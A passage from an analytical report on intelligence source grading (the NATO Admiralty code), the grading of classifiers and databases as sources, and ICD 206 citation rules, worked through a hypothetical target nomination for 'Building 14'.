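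The repeated answers did not support the 2023 finding about mismatched grades. The results differ because the earlier team's measure of error tends to be lower when the average of a person's two answers is close to 0 or 100. People put the matched grades A1 and E5 near the ends of the scale and the mismatched grades A5 and E1 nearer the middle, so the measure favoured matched grades. The 2025 researchers used a new rule that scales the gap between the two answers in two ways and keeps the larger result. Under this rule, the analysts were most consistent on moderately mismatched grades such as A3 and C1, less consistent on A5 and E1, and least consistent on the matched grades. Members of the public were more consistent on moderate mismatches than on extreme ones, with no other significant difference.

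The researchers then applied the new rule to the 2023 data. The average error was 0.20 for moderate mismatches, 0.23 for extreme ones and 0.30 for matched grades, and only the difference between moderate mismatches and matched grades was significant. The new rule mildly penalises answers near the ends of the scale, so this result does not prove that matched grades are harder to read. A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, since people place all three near the middle. C3 had an error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was significant. The original finding may still be partly right, but for now there is no good reason to avoid a grade such as B5 for fear that readers cannot interpret it.

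Analysts and members of the public gave broadly similar answers, so training seems to make little difference to how people read bare grades. Analysts who were inconsistent on one group of grades tended to be inconsistent on the rest, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.51.

Readers apparently treat F and 6, which mean "cannot be judged", as middling grades. Icard describes two experiments by Mandel and colleagues in which the average probability that readers assigned dropped sharply between C and D and between 3 and 4. The average for F fell between those for C and D, and the average for 6 fell between those for 3 and 4. A reader who treats the grades this way would assign a moderate probability to the F6 report that Building 14 is a clinic, even though no analyst had assigned one.

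### Irwin and Mandel's critique

Irwin and Mandel (2019) explain the popularity of B2 by calling it the "accountability sweet spot", a phrase quoted in *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services evaluate testimony. With a B2, an officer can present the information as valuable and its source as trustworthy without sounding overconfident or uncritical. An officer who writes A1 will look careless if the report proves false, and one who writes D4 may have to explain why he sent it at all. If this explanation is right, more training in the definitions will not help much, because officers choose B2 for reasons that have little to do with them.

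Critics also object to the scales themselves. The criteria are so imprecise that analysts can interpret "usually reliable" very differently. Whatever a source's record, its reliability may vary greatly with the kind of information and the circumstances of its collection. NATO's older standard on reliability also did not distinguish primary sources from secondary ones such as R3, or account for whether the source was competent to make the judgment it conveyed.

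Samet blamed the scales, but more than four in five of the captains in his study attributed any problems to how officers used them. Officers given flow charts showing every step of the procedure did no better, which partly supports Samet. But the charts did not address lack of time or fear of blame, and a new scale would not remove those pressures either.

Irwin and Mandel propose a modest remedy, a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves when they evaluate information. In 2024 they suggested that services could have several people evaluate the same information and combine the results. This should reduce random error, but it would not correct a shared habit, because if five officers all write B2 to be safe, the combined grade will still be B2.

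### Proposals to replace the scales

Samet proposed a single number, the probability that a report is true. The analyst would base it on everything available, including the source's record, other reports and the situation. Services would still keep a reliability score for each source, perhaps a separate one for each kind of information, and use it to manage collection or to evaluate a report when they had nothing else to go on. In support, he cited, among other things, a 1970 letter from NATO's intelligence staff that favoured a quantitative scale because it would work across languages and in automated systems.

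The great advantage of a probability over "probably true" is that somebody can check it. If an analyst gives 100 reports a 70 percent chance of being true, about 70 should turn out to be true. Samet expected formidable problems in getting analysts to meet that standard and wanted extensive laboratory and field trials before any change.

Numerical probabilities also avoid the ambiguity of words. In a study by Johnson that Icard cites, officers gave "improbable" an average probability of 17 percent, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Icard rightly objects that raters will still disagree about which figure to write. But that disagreement would be visible, whereas two analysts who both write a grade of 5 may never discover that they mean different things.

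A different difficulty comes from what goes into the number. *From Unreliable Sources* recommends Bayes' rule, under which an analyst starts from the probability that a claim is true before the report arrives and adjusts it by how strongly the report points to the claim. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that militia leaders meet in Building 14. She judges that R1's informant would report such meetings with a probability of 0.6 if they took place and 0.1 if they did not. After the report, the probability is

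(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

A colleague who judges the informant the same way but starts from 10 percent will arrive at 0.40. A record that kept only the results would show a wide disagreement about R1, even though the two analysts agree about the informant and differ only about the district. The essay criticizes the Admiralty code for listing two values without combining them. There is a case for keeping them separate in a record that other people will use, provided the combined figure can appear beside them.

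Icard keeps both scales but makes the credibility score depend on the source's reliability letter. In his logic, an officer orders the possible states of the world from most to least plausible. A message's credibility depends on where it is true among the states that fit the available evidence. The most plausible of these states correspond to degree 1, the most plausible of those remaining to degree 2, and so on down to degree 5. Degree 6 applies when the officer has no valid evidence against which to check the message. After rating the content this way, the officer would revise the ordering according to the source's letter, and the revised ordering would give the final credibility score.

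This follows Samet's finding that the number counts for more, which the 2025 experiments reproduced only as a small effect on one comparison. Icard also shows that a simplified version with three levels on each scale gives the same order as his ranking of nine types of message. That ranking places a false statement by an honest source above a true statement by a dishonest one. An officer who manages informants might well agree with that order, but an officer reviewing a nomination needs to know whether Building 14 is a command post, and for that purpose the true statement is more useful, whatever its source intended. In 2025 researchers still listed comparing Icard's categories with the Admiralty code as future work.

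### The case for keeping the code

The code's main practical advantage is that allied services already use it. A partner can send a grade across a language barrier without explaining its method, and archives hold many years of graded reports that a new scale would not match. Samet's results show that readers broadly agree on how the grades rank, which is enough for deciding what to read first.

Supporters of the grading system also call it quick. Grades are quick to read, but Ringel and colleagues found that assigning one took too long to be worth the effort, and officers may have saved time by defaulting to B2.

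The best argument for using the code in an evidence record is that it grades the source and the information separately. A reviewer who learns that a report is doubtful needs to know whether to find out more about the source or look for other evidence on the building, and a single probability doesn't show which to do. The separate grades help only if graders judge both. Replacing the code would take the alliance considerable effort, and no alternative has yet proved better in the field, so it makes sense to keep the two characters and record the reasons for them alongside.

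Without those reasons, a database of grades could provide very little information. If its grades followed the distribution in the 1968 exercise, about 74.5 percent of items would be B2. Both items in a random pair would be B2 about 56 percent of the time, and a reviewer could not use the grades to decide which deserved more weight. A cut-off at B2, such as Murstad and O'Connor suggest for security alerts, would let through at least four-fifths of the items. A fusion program that replaced each B2 with 81 percent, the average figure Samet's captains gave it, would use the same number for a report that an officer had checked against several others and for one that he had graded in a second to get it accepted.

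## Grading sensors, databases and algorithms as sources

The officers in those studies graded reports from patrols and informants, but much of a fusion system's input comes from satellites, image classifiers and stored records. The criteria for the letter grade (authenticity, trustworthiness and competence) are hard to apply to these sources, since a camera has no motive to lie and a classifier has no reputation beyond its test results. Staff who want a grade on every item must still decide what letter to give R4, the vehicle detection at Building 14, and R5, the old database entry.

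### What counts as the source

Suppose R4 began with a satellite image of the yard. A classifier then marked military-type vehicles in the image, and an analyst confirmed the result. An error at any step could make R4 wrong, and each step has its own kind of track record.

| Part of the source | Its track record | What makes the record out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Resolution, location error, known faults | Damage, or a change in image processing |
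| Classifier version | Errors on images whose contents people already know | Retraining, or a new threshold for reporting a detection |
| Confirming analyst | Earlier confirmations that somebody later checked | A heavier workload, or an unfamiliar type of vehicle |

Operating conditions such as terrain, weather, viewing angle and concealment determine how far any of these records applies to a particular image.

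The word "reliability" can mislead when applied to sensors. Engineers most often measure a machine's reliability by its time to failure, as Blasch, Laskey and colleagues point out in *URREF Reliability versus Credibility in Information Fusion (STANAG 2511)*. A satellite that has worked for ten years without a fault is reliable in that sense, but its images may be too coarse to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

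The US Army manual that Kantor and colleagues reproduce bases a source's reliability letter on "previous reporting from that source". On a strict reading, a retrained classifier starts again at F like any new source, however good the previous version was, because retraining can change any of its answers. But a classifier can build a record much faster than an informant, because staff can run a new version on thousands of images with known contents before anybody relies on it.

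The analyst's confirmation may add very little. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, repeats an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." Even a careful confirmation cannot justify a rating of 1, because the analyst and the classifier looked at the same image and so are not independent sources. The same problem can recur in vetting, where the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency votes on candidate targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the agency's work for Maven from 2022 included producing computer-vision models, so its agreement on R4 could be a second look at its own model's output.

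### Attempts to compute a grade

Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues argued in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation* (FUSION 2010) that NATO's code assumes a fairly small set of sources and sensors whose records staff can track. They thought new sources were becoming the rule. They warned that nobody can infer anything from a collection in which every item is rated F6, and they considered it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspect.

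They suggested that a measure like Google's PageRank could stand in for the missing track record of an unknown blog or partner organisation. PageRank estimates the quality of a web page from the pages that link to it, without checking any facts. They acknowledged that intelligence reports do not link to one another and that nobody had worked out which letter grade should match each score. Such measures can also reward repetition, which is a problem for targeting. If R3 cited R2, R2's score would rise without any new evidence. The method cannot score R4, because other sources do not link to a classifier.

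The survey does mention one numerical threshold. JC3IEDM, a data model for exchanging information between command systems, defines "not usually reliable" as less than 70 percent accurate over time. R1's informant, who was right in four of six checked reports, would get a D under that rule, but one more correct report would put him above 70 percent. A classifier with thousands of test results would at least get a stable letter. But accuracy is a poor measure, because if vehicles stand in 5 percent of yards, software that never reports a vehicle is 95 percent accurate. Ulicny and colleagues similarly complain that, for human sources, correctly reporting that a man is in a café counts as much as correctly warning of an invasion.

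Other researchers have used reliability in calculations. *Multidimensional Approach to Reliability Evaluation of Information Sources* describes a technique called discounting, which gives a sensor or person a reliability between 0 and 1. If the reliability is 0.7, a program assigns 0.7 to the source's claim and leaves the other 0.3 uncommitted, because an unreliable source can still be right. Blasch and colleagues propose weighting evidence by its reliability, credibility, relevance and completeness. The code does not cover relevance, which is the factor R4 needs most.

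*Risk, Trust, and Bias* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) applies the Admiralty code to automated identity checks. Its Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, has three levels of reliability for the source of an identity document and three levels of credibility for the result of the check. The reliability level depends on factors such as the issuing country, the chip and the encryption. A program can then calculate how likely the document is to be valid when, for instance, an unreliable source yields a credible result. This is a useful precedent because people can inspect the properties that determine reliability. The method would be harder to copy in targeting, where staff may never learn which detections were wrong and so cannot correct the probabilities.

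### One classifier, many error rates

A letter grade suggests that a source performs about equally well from one report to the next. Recent tests on radar images show that this assumption can be badly misleading for a classifier. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. The network named the right vehicle 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network again. It still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time from the remaining strip of ground, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

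Shaya also used a newer and harder dataset from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on images from open ground scored 96.8 percent on other images from the same scenes, but only 22.8 percent on images from a city, a factory site and woodland. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes, so the unfamiliar backgrounds had lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training images, averaging 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

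Gaps in the training images can cause a particularly dangerous error when they affect only some vehicle types. When no type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When most types had images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, and the network assigned most of their images to types that had training images at that angle. A classifier trained on military trucks from directly above, but on water tankers only from the side, might therefore label a clinic's tankers as military in an overhead image.

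These percentages do not apply to R4, because naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than spotting a military-type vehicle. But even the newer set had easier conditions than a war zone, because its makers kept the vehicles apart and collected most of the images in light wind without rain.

Published accuracy figures for Maven also vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent a week into the first combat trials. Kraus writes that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if the first figure is the share of objects the software recognised and the second is the share of its detections that were false. Bloomberg's 2024 figures, which the Kyiv Independent repeated, show soldiers correctly identifying a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, or 30 percent in snow. Newer models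 have probably improved on these rates, but a reader still needs to know the weather conditions to judge how accurate Maven is likely to be.

Unlike snow, concealment is the enemy's choice. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists jamming and adversarial interference among the conditions a recognition system should withstand. Staff can infer little from an error rate measured on vehicles parked in the open about how often the classifier will err against a militia that parks under roofs and puts out decoys. The militia can also change its methods once it learns what the classifier misses.

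### From vehicles to a command post

Suppose the classifier reports military-type vehicles at 90 percent of command posts and 30 percent of other buildings, and 10 percent of the candidate buildings are command posts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are command posts, and the classifier reports vehicles at 90 of them. It also reports vehicles at 270 of the other 900. The probability that a building with a detection is a command post is therefore

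90 / (90 + 270) = 0.25.

R4 raises the probability for Building 14 from 10 to 25 percent, but the building is still three times as likely to be something else.

A better classifier would barely change this. Suppose the present one reports vehicles in 95 percent of the yards that contain them and in 5 percent of those that do not. Given the figures above, vehicles would actually be present at about 94 percent of command posts and 28 percent of other buildings, and a perfect classifier would raise the probability only to 27 percent. That classifier would deserve an A, but the evidence for a command post would still be weak because militias also park at depots, checkpoints and homes.

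The starting probability matters much more. If earlier intelligence had narrowed the candidates to a group in which half were command posts, the same detection would raise the probability to 75 percent. If software searched a whole city in which one building in 1,000 was a command post, the detection would raise it to only 0.3 percent. Automated search makes such wide sweeps easy, so a reviewer needs to know which buildings the software considered.

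Changing conditions alter the calculation in ways that a letter cannot convey. The rates below are invented, and each row starts from 10 percent.

| Conditions | Detections at command posts | Detections at other buildings | Probability after a detection | Probability after no detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Snow | 45% | 15% | 25% | 7% |
| District full of truck depots | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
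| Militia hides its vehicles | 20% | 30% | 7% | 11% |

In this example, snow halves the number of detections, but each remaining detection is still as strong evidence of a command post as before. If the militia hides its vehicles, a detection becomes slight evidence against a command post.

In the first row, an empty yard would be stronger evidence than a full one because it would cut the probability from 10 percent to 1.6 percent. But a detector that finds nothing normally produces no item to file. Object detectors do not estimate the probability that a region is empty, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). If the satellite passed over Building 14 five times and the classifier found vehicles once, the nomination could include R4 and omit the other four passes.

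Lai and colleagues give a rule for accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it. The probability that it is correct must exceed 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a check to the loss from a wrong acceptance. If a wrong acceptance is 1,000 times as bad as a check, the threshold is 99.9 percent.

### Why a confidence score is not a grade

If R4 arrives with a confidence score of 0.9, that score does not justify a credibility rating of 1 or 2. The rating depends on how far other information supports the item, whereas the classifier calculates its score from the image alone. An informant's certainty would likewise not be a reason to upgrade R1. In *URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust*, Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues call a sensor's own rating of its information "self-confidence" and distinguish it from whether the information is true.

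The score may not even be a good estimate of how often the classifier is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, calls a detector calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Many classifiers produce scores with a formula called softmax, which converts raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that this formula does not guarantee calibration. Engineers can correct the scores using images with known contents, but the correction often fails when conditions change.

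A US Air Force test shows how far an algorithm's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Developers trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data.

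Calibration can fail even if new images look just like the training images. Suppose a score of 0.9 was correct 90 percent of the time in a test where half the yards contained military vehicles. In a town where only 5 percent of yards contain them, the same score would be correct about 32 percent of the time, because the odds before the detection are 1 to 19 instead of even.

Recalibration has limited benefits. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a study of foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In the work on empty space, a correction fitted to regions of one size reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but on regions of other sizes the error was about as high as without the correction.

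Newer methods are better calibrated. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports an improvement on driving data with ten kinds of artificial damage to camera and laser images. Its method also measures how far a new scene departs from the training data, and a warning based on this measure would be worth including in an evidence record. But the driving data did not include attempts to deceive the detector.

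### Old entries in a trusted database

The reason to trust R5 is its publisher. Ulicny and colleagues argue that users who trust a database's curator don't need to establish how reliable each source in it is. That is sensible, but the curator's endorsement covers an entry only as it stood when last checked. If R5 lists Building 14 as a militia command post and deserved a B2 six years ago, it may not deserve that grade now unless someone has checked the entry since.

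How much that is worth today depends on what the entry describes. If it was 90 percent likely to be right at its last review, and a militia keeps the same command post from one year to the next with a probability of 0.8, the chance that the militia has been there ever since is

0.9 × 0.8⁶ = 0.24.

For an airfield runway with a yearly probability of 0.99, the result would be 0.85. The two entries could share a database, a grade and a review date, but a single expiry period would be too strict for the runway or too lenient for the command post.

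The simplest solution is to grade a dated claim. "A militia used Building 14 as a command post six years ago" can keep its B2. R5 contains no information on whether the militia is there now, so the grade for the claim that it is should stay blank. The record also needs separate dates for the last review and the last observation, since a review date can mislead in the same way as the date on a remark in a target folder.

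### What to record beside the letter

Shaya recommends that researchers publish the gap in viewing angle, and the results for the background alone and the vehicle alone, next to any accuracy figure. An evidence record could follow the same principle. With invented values, the entries for R4 and R5 might look like this:

| Field | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Military-type vehicles stood in the yard | A militia used the building as a command post six years ago |
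| Grade | F3 | B2 |
| Source and version | Satellite sensor, classifier version 7, named analyst | Facility database, edition consulted |
| Measured errors | Misses 5% of yards with vehicles; false reports in 5% of those without | Nobody has audited entries of this type |
| Test conditions | Open ground, clear weather, no concealment | None |
| Last observation | Two days before the nomination | Unknown, at least six years ago |
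| Last review | One day before the nomination | Six years ago |

R4 gets an F because the test took place on open ground and Building 14 is in a town. It gets a 3 because earlier reports of the militia in the district are consistent with vehicles being there but don't mention any.

A practical objection is that staff in combat rarely know such error rates. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and a mandate to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. It adds that the department's evaluation capacity has not kept pace. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. The 90 and 30 percent in the R4 calculation would be even harder to measure, because someone would have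 to know which buildings really were command posts.

If nobody knows the rates, F is the correct grade, and it does not count against the classifier. Analysts can still open the image behind R4, compare it with other reports and assign a credibility number. Ulicny and colleagues' worry that nobody can infer anything from a collection of F6 items applies only if analysts skip these steps.

They can also measure some of the errors with little effort. If analysts checked 100 random detections from the same town and found 70 correct, the true share of correct detections would probably lie between about 60 and 78 percent. Even a rough range can be enough to decide how much weight to give R4. If the classifier reports vehicles at 20 to 50 percent of other buildings, R4 raises the probability of a command post to between 17 and 33 percent. Since readers tend to treat F as a middling grade, the entry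 should also state in words that nobody has tested this version of the classifier in a town.

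## Citing the sources of a nomination under ICD 206

Grades and error rates help a reviewer only if the reviewer can trace the nomination back to the items those measures describe. US intelligence uses citations to make that link. ICD 206, the directive that governs these citations, was issued after a failure in which the link was missing.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological weapons. They attributed this to multiple sources, but nearly all of the information came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who talked to a foreign intelligence service that would not let US officers question him. The Defense HUMINT Service, which ran human sources for the Pentagon, had distributed almost 100 of his reports, while three other people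 had supplied one report each. Curveball had invented his story, and the CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

Intelligence officers had exposed one of the other three before the estimate appeared. He had come to them through an Iraqi exile group, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT sent out a notice that he was a fabricator. But it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts who opened the report had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which the text did not always make obvious. By July they were using it again. His claims appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech and raised no objection. The official later said he had not realised that the information came from this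 man.

The agencies also had no electronic record of which finished papers and briefings relied on which reports. When a report proved false, nobody could reliably find all the analysis based on it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created in 2004 to oversee the intelligence agencies, issued rules on withdrawing reports in August 2005 and the first ICD 206 in October 2007. Readers of the Iraq estimate could not have judged the quantity or quality of the information behind it. The 2007 directive was meant to show readers both, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*.

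A later memorandum, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products*, has replaced the 2005 rules. When an agency recalls a report, it must notify everyone who received the original and explain why. It should link the notice to the original electronically whenever possible. Every agency must be able to find its own products that repeat or rely on a recalled report, and must warn everyone who received those products.

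That last duty depends on citations. If R1's informant turns out to be a fabricator, staff can search for every nomination that cites R1, including the one for Building 14. Without citations they are back to relying on memory. R3 is a harder case. If an agency recalls R2 because the militia staged the call, no notice will appear on R3 unless somebody has recorded that R3 repeats R2. (Removing a recalled item's effect from a score that a program has already calculated is harder still.)

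### What a citation must contain

*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ODNI, 2015), the current text of the directive, requires numbered endnotes called "source reference citations". Analysts must add one wherever they name a source in the text or rely on a source for a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a statement of confidence. Each endnote therefore belongs to a particular statement, whereas the sample target folders list their sources separately.

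An endnote has nine elements. An analyst who took R2 and R3 for separate evidence might fill them in like this, with invented details:

| Element | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the endnote | Secret | Secret |
| Originator | National Security Agency | Partner country's intelligence service |
| Identifier | SIG-204 | LIA-877 |
| Title | Supplies for a militia commander | Location of a militia commander |
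| Date of issue | 4 March | 9 March |
| Page, if applicable | 1 | 2 |
| Classification of the information used | Top Secret | Secret |
| Classification of the whole report | Top Secret | Secret |
| Source descriptor | Intercepted call; the unit usually transcribes correctly but has misidentified speakers | Service with a good record; the report does not explain how it learned of the house |

Both citations are complete, but nothing in them connects the two items. The dates don't connect them because an endnote gives the date of issue, not the date of the call, which took place on 3 March. Analysts have to describe the age of the information only if it differs significantly from the date of publication, and a six-day difference would probably not count as significant. None of the nine elements is a grade, although the analyst could put one in the descriptor.

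ODNI adds that a citation should refer to the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. This rule can expose the duplication, because to follow it with R3, the analyst has to find out where the partner service got its information. If the partner replies that it came from a call on 3 March in which one man told another to bring supplies to the commander's house, the analyst can match that call to R2. The statement about the house by the water tower then gets one endnote instead of two, which matches its single origin.

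Applied strictly, the rule removes R3 from the nomination. Another officer may then find R3 in a database, see that the nomination does not cite it, and add it as fresh confirmation. To prevent this, the directive allows an optional "appended reference citation" for supplementary material, which must include a reason for listing it. The reason for R3 could be "Repeats the call cited for the commander's house." An evidence record should always keep derivative items in this way.

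The Iraq estimate also gives a good reason to check original documents. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service sent the CIA three reports about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and presented one as the verbatim text of the agreement. An analyst comparing the reports with one another would have found them consistent. The US embassy in Rome received copies of the underlying documents in October 2002, but the CIA did not check them for months. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as they saw them. The signatures and letterhead were wrong, and one document mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA recalled all three reports in April 2003.

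The rule uses "should", whereas the citation requirement uses "shall", and an analyst can follow the rule only as far as the partner's answers allow. If the partner refuses to explain, the analyst ought to note the refusal in the descriptor, because an unknown origin is a reason not to count R3 as confirmation.

ICD 206 also requires the text to explain a source's relevance if a reader who opened the source would not see it. The men in R2 never mention Building 14, so the nomination would have to state that the district's water tower stands beside the building and cite the map or image that shows it. If staff later find a second tower across the district, a reviewer can see which step failed.

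### Describing one source and all of them

The source descriptor briefly describes whatever affects a source's quality or credibility. ODNI lists possible factors, including the source's access, motivation, bias and expertise, the age of the information, technical details of its collection, and possible deception. The Admiralty grade omits several of these. For example, it does not record how R1's informant came to know of the meetings. If R5's database edition is recent but its information is six years old, the directive requires a descriptor because of the information's age alone.

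Descriptors can still mislead. The Iraq estimate called Curveball a defector whom the intelligence agencies considered credible. The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted the man. They also left out that no US agency had direct access to him and that the service handling him found him difficult to control, which an honest descriptor could have included in perhaps two sentences.

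When citing an intelligence report, analysts must take the source descriptor from the report itself. If they change it substantially, they must say so and give their reasons. This stops an analyst from quietly making a useful source sound more reliable. It also means that a descriptor with little detail is repeated in later reports unless someone corrects it and explains the correction.

A source summary statement covers all the sources together. It should give the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments, and state which ones meaningfully agree or conflict. For Building 14 it might read:

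> The judgment depends mainly on one intercepted call, which does not name the building. A fairly reliable informant separately reports militia meetings there. A partner's report repeats the call and adds no evidence. Imagery shows military-type vehicles, which are also common at other buildings. The database entry describes the building as it was six years ago.

A reviewer could read this source summary statement in 20 seconds and learn more than from a list of five sources. Yet analysts are freest to skip this part of the directive, because ODNI "strongly" encourages it, more so as the number and complexity of the sources grow, but does not require it. Fused nominations most need these statements because they draw on many sources of different kinds.

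The summary statement is also the best place for contrary evidence. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's mobile plants supposedly took out of one site. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up the wall to deceive them. They could have been right, but readers needed to know about the conflict.

The endnotes alone would not guarantee that the record includes contradicting reports. An analyst must cite a report that Building 14 is a clinic if they present that as an alternative hypothesis or lower their stated confidence because of it. If the analyst ignores the report, ICD 206 leaves the same gap as the target-folder rules. ODNI also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists and forbids adding citations only to show how widely they searched. Those rules are sensible for a paper that busy officials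 have to read, but an evidence record has a different purpose and should include every contradicting item.

### Which nominations the directive covers

ICD 206 applies to a target nomination only if the nomination belongs to a type of analytic product that the intelligence agencies have designated in consultation with ODNI, which keeps a central list. The product must also convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information, come from an agency's analytic component, and go to consumers outside that agency. The definition includes databases, graphics and interactive publications, so a fused map that one agency supplied to a command could qualify if its type were on the list. A nomination that a command's own staff generated and used would be outside the definition.

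ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, the text of ICD 208, extends the requirement somewhat by calling for ICD 206 sourcing in all analytic products that agencies intend for outside customers, with no mention of a list. But it too binds only the intelligence agencies. The firmest basis for applying ICD 206 to a nomination is the Joint Chiefs' instruction, which requires staff to source target folders in accordance with ICD 206. The exceptions to that instruction therefore also matter, including those for plainly military equipment and for crises.

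Under ICD 206, an agency can request an exemption for a type of product if mission-critical circumstances would consistently prevent compliance. More important for targeting, an agency that cannot feasibly include the sources in time may issue the product without them. The directive's examples are urgent requirements in a crisis and "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations". The agency must then reissue the product with its sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days.

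This is a reasonable compromise for most analysis. Officials may consult an assessment of a country's army for months, and those who read it after the first few weeks will have the sources. A nomination, however, may lead to an irreversible decision the same afternoon. Suppose a commander approves a strike on Building 14 four hours after the nomination arrives, and the sourced version follows on day 30. Its endnotes would show that R3 repeated R2, which would help investigators and might stop staff from reusing R3 against another building. But they would come too late to serve the directive's stated purpose of helping readers assess the sources, because the commander would already have ordered the attack.

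The allowance exists because people need time to write citations. That is a fair reason for it when people write the product, but a much weaker one when a fusion tool does. The tool has to read R1 to R5 to combine them, so it could attach their identifiers, originators and dates without delaying anybody. Descriptors and summary statements do take human effort. A better rule for strikes would require the automatic elements before approval, with a warning that nobody has yet described the sources, and allow the 30 days only for the rest.

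### Public, commercial and AI-derived sources

When ODNI wrote the 2015 text, it expected new kinds of source that would not fit the text's nine elements and provided for separate standards for them. One of these is Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, on publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. ODNI issued it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 standard that was never public, as Federal News Network reported.

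The standard includes citation rules for AI. Pangea Research explains that an AI tool counts as a source and that a citation needs enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed. For a model that identifies objects in images, this means citing its training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the tool's name, version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds).

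For R4, those details would be a great improvement on a bare label, but a reader could still misinterpret them. Precision, like a confidence score, depends on how common the vehicles are. At its recorded error rates, R4's classifier would have a precision of 95 percent in a test where half the yards contained military vehicles, but only 50 percent in a town where one yard in 20 does. An analyst who copied the test figure into the endnote would comply with the checklist but misinform the reviewer. The citation should therefore also include the share of test yards that contained military vehicles.

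Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's sample descriptors for generative AI. The descriptor names a platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It shows a reader what the analyst asked for but not whether the answer was right. If the tool did draw on articles in the magazine, they would be the more original sources, and the analyst should open and cite them.

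The same point applies to fusion tools. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that agencies can now cite inferences, judgments or scores from AI, along with how the AI determined them. Suppose a tool gave Building 14 a score of 0.8 as a command post. An endnote with the tool's name, version and accuracy could look complete without mentioning R1 to R5. The rule on original sources should prevent this if analysts treat the score as a derivative product and also cite the items it is based on. According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 also covers data providers that are not the original source. The citation should then include who created the data, where it is hosted and what changes the provider made.

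Whether the standard applies to R4 may depend on who owns the satellite. Pangea Research classes a commercial satellite image as commercially available information, so a detection in one would be covered. An image from a government satellite is neither public nor commercial. MeriTalk reports that the standard applies to products that combine all types of source, but the standard's title limits it to the open and commercial material in them. An agency could sensibly follow the same rules for a classifier that works on classified images. An article in The Cipher Brief argues for extending the sourcing standards more broadly, to cover AI data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

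Both texts appear to be the latest public versions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists ICD 206 with its 2015 date and ICS 206-01 with its 2024 date. Both texts could change, because ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, has a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

### How long the sources last

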